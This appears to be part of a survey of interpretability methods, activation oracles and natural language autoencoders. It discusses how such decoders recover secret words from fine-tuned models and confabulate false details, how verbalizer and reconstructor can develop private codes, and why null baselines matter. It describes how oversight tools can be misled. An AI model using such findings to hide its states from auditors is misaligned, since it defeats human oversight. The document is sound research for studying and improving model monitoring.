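Karvonen and colleagues also looked for tendencies in models they had fine-tuned on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They gave each model a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then gave the oracle the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and the original model. An auditing agent could typically identify the topic of the bad advice from the oracle's descriptions, although the request did not mention that topic. An earlier method for comparing models did equally well.

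#### One text, three answers

The most convincing evidence so far comes from natural language autoencoders. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate version of each of four models to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", making twelve in total. They then applied the published verbalizers without further training.

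Three versions of a model each had a different secret word. Readouts named a version's own word at 12% to 25% of the positions where all three versions had read exactly the same text, which contained none of the secret words. They named another version's word at no more than 2.8% of these positions. The text and the verbalizer were the same for all three versions, so the difference must come from the target model's activations.

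Comparing readouts from models with different secrets is necessary because some words appear regardless of the secret. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "book" appeared in 40% of the readouts for Qwen2.5-7B models that were hiding a different word. An auditor who tested only the model hiding "book" would greatly overestimate how well the method works.

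Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, also recovered hidden words, but found that further training can backfire. They used versions of Qwen3-8B that gave hints about a hidden word. An oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. Many of the activations it was given came from replies containing hints, so it could have worked out some words from the text. But recovery remained strong when the model wrote a controlled text that gave no clues to the word.

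They then trained new oracles on activations from the secret-keeping models. An oracle named the hidden word only 35% of the time if it had trained on a model hiding that word, and 71% if it had trained on a model hiding a different one. The training questions and answers were the same for every oracle. The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout training but never helped with an answer. A probe could still detect the word inside the oracle. These results complicate the suggestion that a verbalizer should train on the same kind of data as its target, although Li and colleagues had taught their verbalizer facts rather than training it on the target's activations.

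#### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which answers are right, so even an oracle that is right half the time is hard to use. *Building Better Activation Oracles* suggests asking a question ten times and keeping only answers that at least eight attempts agree on. On the secret-word task, this raised the share of correct answers from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of cases still had an answer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters and also found that agreement works well for free-text answers. Asking an oracle to state its confidence gave no useful signal.

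Agreement among a verbalizer's answers doesn't show whether they come from the model's state or only its input. The verbalizer could give the same answer every time by inferring Pakistan from the name Mohammad Aziz.

### States that arise in a single conversation

Most auditors want to know what an ordinary model is doing in a particular conversation, rather than which word someone trained a model to hide. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested this with Qwen3 models in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* and found much weaker results.

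In one test, the model solved problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers inserted the same neutral words into both runs, for example "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations for those words, so only the earlier context differed. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems, and it never identified what was missing. As with PersonaQA, though, nobody had shown that the activations for these words encoded the missing fact.

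In another test, the oracle had to detect sycophancy from reasoning that never mentioned the user. A model is sycophantic when it changes its answer to match a user's preference. The oracle reached an AUC of 0.60, meaning it ranked a sycophantic reply above an independent one 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on the same examples it was trained on.

*Building Better Activation Oracles*, which shares an author with both the original oracle paper and the critique, attributes much of the poor result on sycophancy to calibration. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, even when they give "Yes" a higher probability where it is correct than where it isn't. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. Calibration may not fully explain the earlier result, which was already an AUC, unless Jakkli and colleagues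 calculated it from the yes-or-no answers alone.

The critics also asked oracles why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the answers in 2,300 cases were correct and specific, or about 5% after excluding those that a language model could work out from the preceding text. In 15 cases, the critics then edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to reconsider. The oracle's answer changed to match the new reason in eight of them, but each time it repeated a keyword from the text just before the activations it had received. The follow-up paper replies that oracles need more than a few activations to answer such questions. When oracles received activations from the last 50 tokens instead of one, their average score for explaining why a model changed its reasoning rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5, which was higher than the score of a model that read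 the full text.

When Jakkli and colleagues asked an activation oracle about topics that Chinese models censor, it answered at least as well without activations as with them, so it had evidently learned the facts in its own training. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends a run without activations as a standard check.

The oracles were surprisingly good at detecting a faint "pirate" direction that the researchers added to the model's activations. They detected it before a language model reading the output could find any change. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning a secret into a model may similarly add a strong bias to its activations, which would explain why oracles can find a secret word but not a missing fact. A secret word that biases the activations throughout a conversation may be much easier to detect than a suspicion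 that the model forms in response to one message.

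## Are the claims in a fluent explanation true?

An NLA readout that correctly names a model's secret word will usually make several other claims, many of them false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6's NLA on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then picked out the checkable claims in each readout, sorted them by specificity, and compared them with the text. The text supported 64% of the claims about its theme, 28% of the claims about named people and things, and 24% of the claims about details such as quotations.

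Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the readout referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Haiku sometimes misclassified claims. It also could only check claims about the input, which is a more serious limitation. No text can confirm that a model is "deciding to soften bad news", so the error rate for claims about the model's thinking is unknown. Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recommend treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for the others. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody has tested whether the two rates are similar.

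### Other models, and the effect of training

NLAs for smaller models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of their claims. The judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had to quote the relevant passage for every claim it marked as supported or contradicted. An unsupported claim is not always false, because readouts often predict what comes next, and the judge saw only the text up to the activation.

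In one example, the text said that "Jonn Hart" is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The readout correctly described a sentence revealing someone's real name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. Two of the invented surnames look a little like "Grizzell", so the activation may have held a trace of that name's spelling.

Training does not seem to reduce false claims. In Anthropic's NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models and found that the rate rose by up to 11 percentage points. The two groups used different target models and judges, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

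Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA output mainly for its themes, and trust a specific claim more when it recurs. They tested whether recurring claims are more reliable by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how often the earlier readouts repeated a claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more often true. But the ten activations come from one model reading nearly the same text, and one verbalizer describes them all, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent reports. A mistake that the verbalizer tends to make about a certain kind of text will recur too.

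### Invented answers from activation oracles

An activation oracle can also go wrong because it responds to a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles by training them on LatentQA's questions and answers. When they asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it produced a fabricated, unrelated explanation involving memorable brand names.

The oracles' scores also shifted by about 10% in either direction when the researchers reworded a question. The wordings included "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", the second of which already contains a possible answer. The researchers find an oracle's inventions harder to recognize than an NLA's, because the oracle can build a story around the question. They trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems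 worse.

### Where the false details come from

One likely source is the warm start, which trains the verbalizer to imitate Claude's notes on what a model reading a snippet must be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt for these notes "leads the witness", but they chose it because they wanted the warm start to resemble the verbalizer's eventual task. They also used mostly ordinary text instead of chats, since ordinary text contains no AI assistant whose thoughts Claude could speculate about. They did not carefully study whether this reduced the bias.

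Under the prompt, Claude could also include examples from the text and had to be "specific and precise". Claude could do this accurately because it had the snippet. The verbalizer has only one activation, so it has to guess any name or quotation that the activation doesn't contain. Training it on Claude's notes rewards it for writing names and quotations anyway.

Evidence suggests that such details are often missing. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained linear probes on single activations from Qwen2.5-7B. After correction for chance, the probes' recovery rate was about 6% for specific facts and about 18% for the overall topic. Li and colleagues' inverters also lost such details when given only one activation.

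The verbalizer's own inferences can add more false details, and the later training does not directly discourage a wrong name that helps the reconstructor more than no name would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting individual claims from readouts and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most, but deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The pattern was noisy, and they describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

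### An NLA trained on false statements

If an NLA needed true sentences to reconstruct well, one that started with false sentences would have to become truthful or reconstruct badly. Two researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, in an experiment that *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites. They trained one NLA with a normal warm start and another with a warm start on false text. To produce the false text, they told Claude to identify the important features of each snippet and then write related nonsense that was entirely false. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

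After training, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the readouts for 1,000 new texts with the texts themselves:

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged plausible after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged plausible after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start eventually reconstructed almost as well as the normal NLA, although more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. The normal NLA's claims became less plausible as its reconstruction improved. So an NLA can reach a high FVE without producing truthful text.

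The researchers suggest two explanations. First, the false notes were partly true, because Claude nearly always quoted the snippet's final word correctly. The last paragraph of a readout, which describes this word, matters most for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, Claude's false statements still depended on the text. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood when the text is about textiles and another when it is about sports, the reconstructor can learn what each kind indicates.

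This was one small model with a reduced training set, and even its normally trained NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. But the Opus NLA had a lower FVE (0.61), so comparing the two models also gives no reason to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

#### Removing Carthage

The same researchers also ran two tests with results more favorable to the method. In the first, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's notes. The verbalizer reliably repeated this sentence after the warm start, but stopped completely within 100 steps of the reconstruction training, about an eighth of the total.

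In the second test, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the notes themselves, for example by comparing a list of stores to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of readouts still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, two out of 1,000 mentioned it, neither with affection.

The likely reason is that readouts were limited to 150 tokens. Words about Carthage took up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another, so the verbalizer earned a higher reward by using that space for something else. This is good evidence that reconstruction training removes opinions that Claude adds to every text.

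A bias that depends on the text could survive training, however. Suppose Claude had written "the model suspects a test" in its notes whenever a snippet looked like an exam question. That phrase would help the reconstructor recognize activations from exam questions, so training could preserve it even if the target model suspected nothing.

### How much does each claim matter?

Dingeto tested whether the reconstruction depends on the individual claims in a readout. The test used the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B and a score based on the cosine between the original and reconstructed activations:

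score = (cosine − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here "chance" is the average cosine between a reconstruction and an unrelated activation. A score of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match. The readouts scored 0.84 on average. A language model then changed one specific claim at a time, for example by replacing a name with a different one, and Dingeto measured how far the score fell:

effect of a claim = score(original readout) − score(readout with that claim changed)

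Of 1,517 claims, only 2.1% had an effect above 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. The edits had to be very small to give a fair result. When Dingeto tried a different model as the editor, nearly a third of its edits were invalid, mostly because they also rewrote the surrounding words. These invalid edits made the claims look about seven times as important as they were.

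The 2% is a lower bound, because the test misses some information the activation contains. In a control with a topic the activation was known to encode, a related procedure detected the topic only 28% of the time. Many of the audited claims were also false to begin with, and replacing one wrong name with another may not make the description worse.

Changing the entire readout had much larger effects:

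| Change to the readout | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 |

Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the general meaning of a readout and hardly at all on its specific facts. The first part fits the table well, but the second may be too strong. An independent researcher replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in the readouts of Anthropic's released NLAs at once, and the FVE fell by 0.39. Replacing the descriptions of topic and style instead reduced it by only 0.10. The details may therefore matter as a group even if each one matters little. For example, five wrong but typical Korean names could together indicate to the reconstructor that a text is about Korean history, and changing one of them would have little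 effect.

Either way, a high score for the whole readout gives an analyst almost no reason to believe any particular name in it.

### Private codes

A false claim can also help the reconstructor because the two halves of the NLA have learned to use it as a signal. To look for such signals, Dingeto trained a small language model on stories from a fixed template, so that he knew the right description of every activation. Each story introduced a person, a place and an object before the point where Dingeto recorded the activation, and an activity and a discovery after it.

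In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later juggled and found a bead. The readout had her at a market with a mirror, and predicted that she would paint and find a shell. It still scored 0.94. These are the effects of changing each claim:

| Claim in the readout | Correct answer | Fall in the score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
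| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and barely on the true one. The word "mirror" gave the reconstructor information about the activation, but it didn't mean that Mia had a mirror. Dingeto calls this a *private code*, and such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

To show that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with this verbalizer. The share of claims in the affected categories that influenced the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their influence. A reconstructor that was simply worse would have reduced the influence of true claims too.

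These were small models trained only on template stories, so the codes may be less common in NLAs for ordinary language models. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* looked for private conventions in two of Anthropic's released NLAs and found them in the one for Gemma-3-12B but not the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Why no reconstruction score can rule them out

In the same paper, Kevin Denamganaï proves that a reconstruction score cannot show whether words have their usual meanings. The argument is short:

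1. Take any trained NLA, and choose a rule that exchanges texts in pairs. For example, it could swap "suspects a test" and "trusts the user" wherever they occur.
2. Apply the rule to everything the verbalizer writes.
3. Reverse the rule before the text reaches the reconstructor.
4. The reconstructor now receives exactly the same text as before, so it produces the same activation and gets the same score.

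If σ is the rule and σ⁻¹ reverses it, the two cancel out:

reconstructor(σ⁻¹(σ(text))) = reconstructor(text)

Someone reading the text between steps 2 and 3 would believe that the model suspects a test, when the original readout meant that it trusts the user. Both versions would have the same FVE, so the reader could not tell from even a perfect score which one they were reading.

The proof shows only what is possible, and Denamganaï notes that his propositions leave room for a correlation between reconstruction and accuracy in real NLAs. The warm start and the penalty for drifting from it also favor ordinary English, so they would discourage most wholesale swaps of meaning. They have much less effect on claims where the warm-started verbalizer already gave similar probabilities to the alternatives, such as which of two names to write, and these claims are also the most often false.

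### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld raise a different problem, which would remain even if every word kept its usual meaning. Their example is a readout containing two claims, that a state occurs at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim *identifies* the state by when it occurs, while the second *explains* it by what it does.

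The reconstruction score doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, although in practice the explanation will often affect the score somewhat. The reconstructor only has to produce the right activation. If the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" are enough for that, the explanation can be deleted without lowering the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

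Researchers can test an explanation by intervening on the model's internals. Šekrst and Geld describe an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", as expected if the model uses this feature to find the capital. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first describes how the model got from the question to Texas.

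On this view, Anthropic's deletion test is less reassuring than it looks. All the deleted claims were about the input, so none of them explained what a state does. And if the reconstructor relies more on related false claims than on unrelated ones, true claims may matter most only because they are closest to the right topic.

Šekrst and Geld propose that an NLA report should list the two kinds of claim separately and mark each explanation as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. An analyst could begin by editing the explanation and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score provides no support for that explanation. If it does, the analyst can take the difference between the two reconstructions as a direction, add it to the target model's activations, and check whether the model's behavior changes as the explanation predicts.

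### Evidence that the text carries real information

The reconstructor still depends mostly on what an NLA readout means, not on a code hidden in its phrasing or the order of its points. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased readouts, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, and the gap did not grow during training. Dingeto's result for paraphrases agrees with this.

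But a private code like "mirror" could pass the same test. The French word still means a mirror, so translation would preserve both the signal and the false claim. Removing contradictions from the readouts substantially reduced the FVE. At least one of two contradictory claims must be false, so this result fits the idea that false claims can carry useful information.

Anthropic's researchers also compared the readouts with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers label each direction based on the texts where it is most active. The two methods generally agreed well. Their agreement is valuable evidence because a sparse autoencoder doesn't write sentences and can't continue a story. But its labels tend to describe broad concepts, while NLA claims are often more specific, so the agreement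 supports the themes of a readout much more than its details.

Lek and colleagues measured how useful the readouts are to someone who can't see the original text. Using only a readout from one of Anthropic's released NLAs, a judge model correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties of the text, such as its topic, tense or language. It also picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 97% of the time.

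A harder version of the task paired similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge had to say who lent the book, once with the readout for the right text and once with the readout for the other. Early in training, the right readout made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the wrong readout did. A few hundred training steps later, the ratio was about three to eleven. The readouts had come to contain more information about the particular text, even as more of their claims became false.

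These results are compatible because a false statement can be informative. A readout that gives the name Gellell instead of Grizzell is wrong, but it can still help a reader pick the right text from a list. However, it will mislead an auditor who wants to know which person the model is representing.

### Changing the reward

Several researchers have tried to make NLA claims more accurate by changing what the training rewards. Lek and colleagues begin with a weakness of the usual reward. The reconstructor has to commit to a single guess, and its best guess depends only on the average of all the activations that fit the text. For activations of length one, the smallest possible average error is

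error = 2 − 2 · ‖average of the activations that fit the text‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The four directions average to zero, so the error without any text is 2. The true statement "it is horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

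Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and rewards the verbalizer when the text helps to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between right and up, "it is horizontal" settles the matter. The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support:

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | New NLA, usual reward | Flow-NLA |
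|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's readouts were about as useful to the judge as those from the usual training. Most claims still lack support despite the improvement, which comes mainly from keeping false claims from increasing during training, because the new reward still doesn't check whether a claim is true.

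The researcher who swapped names and numbers tried adding such a check for Qwen 3.6 27B, giving the verbalizer a higher reward when the names and numbers in its readout appeared in the original text. After 800 training steps, the share of names and numbers that appeared in the text had risen from 12% to 42%, and the FVE had not fallen. This shows that the false details were not necessary for good reconstruction. But Lek and colleagues warn that checking readouts against the text would bias them away from information that only the activation contains. The check would penalize a readout for correctly naming "moon" as a secret word if the word never appeared in the conversation, and finding such secrets is one of the main reasons to use an NLA.

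Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction. The reward went up because the verbalizer rearranged its sentences, but the audit of individual claims showed no improvement. Using an outside judge to choose the most truthful of five readouts reduced the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

*RECAP*, the approach that worked better, changes the target model instead of the NLA. While the target model trains, simple linear predictors learn to read chosen facts from its activations, and the model is trained to keep those facts readable. In the template stories, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. With Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, 44% of the words the NLA reported from the input were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP.

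RECAP requires further training of the target model, and most of its benefit disappears within a few hundred steps if later training leaves out the predictors. It also works only for facts that someone chose in advance, so it would not help an auditor find a hidden goal that nobody had thought to look for.

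## What should a readout be compared with?

An activation oracle that names a secret word 21% of the time could be impressive or useless, depending on how often it would name that word for a model with no secret. A null baseline measures that rate. Without one, an analyst can't tell how much of a readout comes from the activation and how much the decoder would have produced anyway.

### A brain scan of a dead salmon

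The best-known demonstration of this problem comes from neuroscience. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what each person was feeling. They divided the scan into 8,064 small cubes, called voxels, and looked for voxels where the signal was stronger during the photographs than during rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, they found 16. Chance alone should produce about

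8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

Neighboring voxels are not independent, partly because standard processing blurs them together, so false positives tend to form clusters. One cluster, of 81 cubic millimeters, was inside the salmon's brain cavity, where a researcher would expect a real response. When Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, no voxels remained significant, even at much looser thresholds.

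In a journal article with the same title, Bennett and colleagues reported that about a quarter of the relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used such a correction. The salmon result shows that those studies' method could find brain activity where there was none, but it doesn't show that the studies were wrong.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation of a system that contains no relevant mechanism. Such systems are easy to make in AI research. Replacing a network's weights with random numbers produces a network that has learned nothing but still turns text into activations.

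### Networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomized the weights of trained image networks layer by layer, starting at the output. A saliency map that explains a network's decision should change when the network loses what it has learned. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorize the wrong labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, so their maps should also have differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

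Two methods, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, passed both tests. The plain gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the output, and Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation gave the same map however much of the network the researchers randomized. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, but the map differed from the original in which pixels it marked as counting for or against the answer. Someone comparing the two maps by eye could easily have missed this difference.

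*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of comparing maps from trained and random networks depends on the images. It used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the two kinds of network. If a picture contains only a bird, a good map and an uninformative one may both outline the bird. A test of readouts likewise needs prompts for which a good decoder and an uninformative one would give different outputs. If every prompt is obviously an exam, a decoder that detects the model's suspicion that it is being tested and a decoder that detects only the topic will both print "test".

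#### Random answers

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomized the labels instead of the network. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using the internal states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and used that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these assignments, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

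| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the larger one learned random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0).

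Other researchers accept the need for a control but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the control task always gives it the same label, so the task becomes a memory exercise that doesn't resemble natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts a language model scored 74% on a control task. This made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success with random labels must come from the probe alone.

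An activation oracle is a whole language model, so it can probably memorize far more than either of Hewitt and Liang's probes. To find out how much, a researcher could train a second oracle on the same activations with randomly reassigned answers. If the second oracle learned those answers just as easily, the original oracle's accuracy would be informative only on examples held out from training.

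#### Labels for a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders, which break activations into directions from a learned dictionary. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each input token with fresh noise, even when the same token appeared again.

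For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 directions, based on the texts that activated them most. It then used each label to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other texts. In the larger models, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

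One direction in a fully randomized network was active for "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A language model looked for a common meaning in a few texts and wrote a label describing nouns for individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something". But the texts shared only a string of letters, and the network had learned nothing about authority.

Most directions in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while directions in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, and some of those directions still had accurate labels. So the trained networks contained more abstract features, but the usual score didn't measure this difference.

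A researcher can also randomize part of the decoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of sparse autoencoders at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behavior, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The restricted autoencoders were not as random as a fully random decoder, because their other parts could still learn and one version could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees. The results still show that good scores don't require the directions that full training finds.

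### Structure that comes from the data

An untrained network differs somewhat from the dead salmon in the fMRI study because it processes real text. The word "Stark" always produces the same input vector, so a direction that detects "Stark" correctly describes something in the activations.

Heap and colleagues show why random layers needn't destroy such structure. Suppose an input x combines a few active features z, using a matrix D that assigns each feature a direction:

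x = D z

A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix R produces

R x = (R D) z

The same features are active but in different directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which seemed to preserve or even strengthen the structure in small simulations. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results with language.

Whether this structure counts as a finding depends on the claim. In one experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. Probes on the input token vectors already explained about 45% of the variation in location, and they still explained about 38% after those vectors had passed through randomized layers. Most of the location information was therefore present before the first layer, so the probes' success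 doesn't show that the layers built a map of the world. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomized ones, and this advantage was statistically clear by the end of the network. Training had also shaped the input vectors, so the comparison shows only what the layers added.

Another experiment used BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none could be distinguished statistically from probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. The probes therefore gave no clear evidence that BERT's training had added anything. The activations can still contain information about sentiment, because words like "terrible" reveal a lot and are detectable in the activations of random networks too.

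### Explanations as estimates

The position of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, much like an average from a survey. They compute it from limited data under certain assumptions, so they should report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. A simple test repeats the whole analysis on B null systems, such as networks with random weights, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the real one:

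p = (1 + number of null results at least as good) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 null systems gives a result as good as the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. According to the paper, some nulls take little compute even for large models, because they need at most one run of the network.

The null analysis has to include the analyst's search. If she looked through 2,000 cells for the best match to "suspicion", she must search each null display the same way and compare the best matches. Checking only her chosen cell in the null displays would make an accidental hit look rare.

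An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong, because other explanations might pass as well. The paper calls a question *identifiable* if the evidence could in principle single out one answer. In its example, a small network copies an input X, either 0 or 1, into two internal values, A and B. The output is 1 if either of them is 1. To test whether A alone explains the output, a researcher sets B to 0 and finds that the output still equals X. B alone also passes this test, as do A and B together. More data of this kind will never distinguish the three explanations.

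A different intervention can distinguish the explanations. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, so B alone can't be the explanation. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A alone in the same way. Only the explanation that includes both A and B fits all the results.

Readouts have the same problem. Running a decoder on 20 random networks won't show whether the word "test" in a readout reflects the model's suspicion that it is being tested or only an exam-like prompt. When the evidence fits several explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses.

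### Baselines for readouts

Six comparisons can each rule out a different explanation of why the decoder printed a word or got an answer right.

| Compare with the readout of | A clear difference is evidence against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A random vector of the same length | The decoder prints this for any vector | It prints this for any real activation |
| A shuffled activation, taken from another text | The readout would fit most texts | It reflects only the topic or wording of this text |
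| An untrained target reading the same text | The input tokens and the network's design are enough | Training added only a better summary of the text |
| A matched control prompt | The wording that both prompts share is enough | The prompts differ in some other way |
| The text alone, with no activation | A model could answer as well by reading the text | The decoder is better at answering this kind of question |
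| Another model's activation for the same text | The text and the decoder are enough | The models differ in something other than the property of interest |

A random vector is the easiest baseline to beat. Suppose a verbalizer writes "the model is preparing a clear, structured answer" for every real activation. It was not trained on random vectors and may produce nonsense for one, so the sentence would seem to reveal something about the particular activation being read. Comparing it with the readout of a shuffled activation, meaning a real one taken from a different input, would expose the problem, because the verbalizer would write the same sentence for both.

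An untrained target creates a similar difficulty, because a verbalizer trained on a normal model may fail on a random network only because the activations have an unfamiliar format. Heap and colleagues avoided this by training a new autoencoder for each random network, but doing the same with an NLA would take a lot of compute. For the logit lens, the researcher should randomize the layers and keep the trained output matrix, since a random output matrix would produce random words whatever the activation contained.

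Another model's activation works best as a baseline when the two models are closely related. Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer based on Ministral to read activations from Llama. It scored 0.00 on countries' currencies, compared with 0.79 for a Llama verbalizer, and no more than 0.20 on any of the six kinds of facts. A difference between the readouts of two unrelated models may therefore show only that the decoder can't read one model's activations. Comparing fine-tuned versions of the same model, such as those that hid "moon", "ship" or "snow", is much more informative.

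In tests by Li and colleagues, the text-only baseline matched the trained verbalizer on average. Comparing a readout with this baseline is most useful when an auditor wants to learn something the transcript doesn't reveal. Someone who only wants a summary of what the activation contains may not mind that the text contains it too.

#### Comparisons in the original papers

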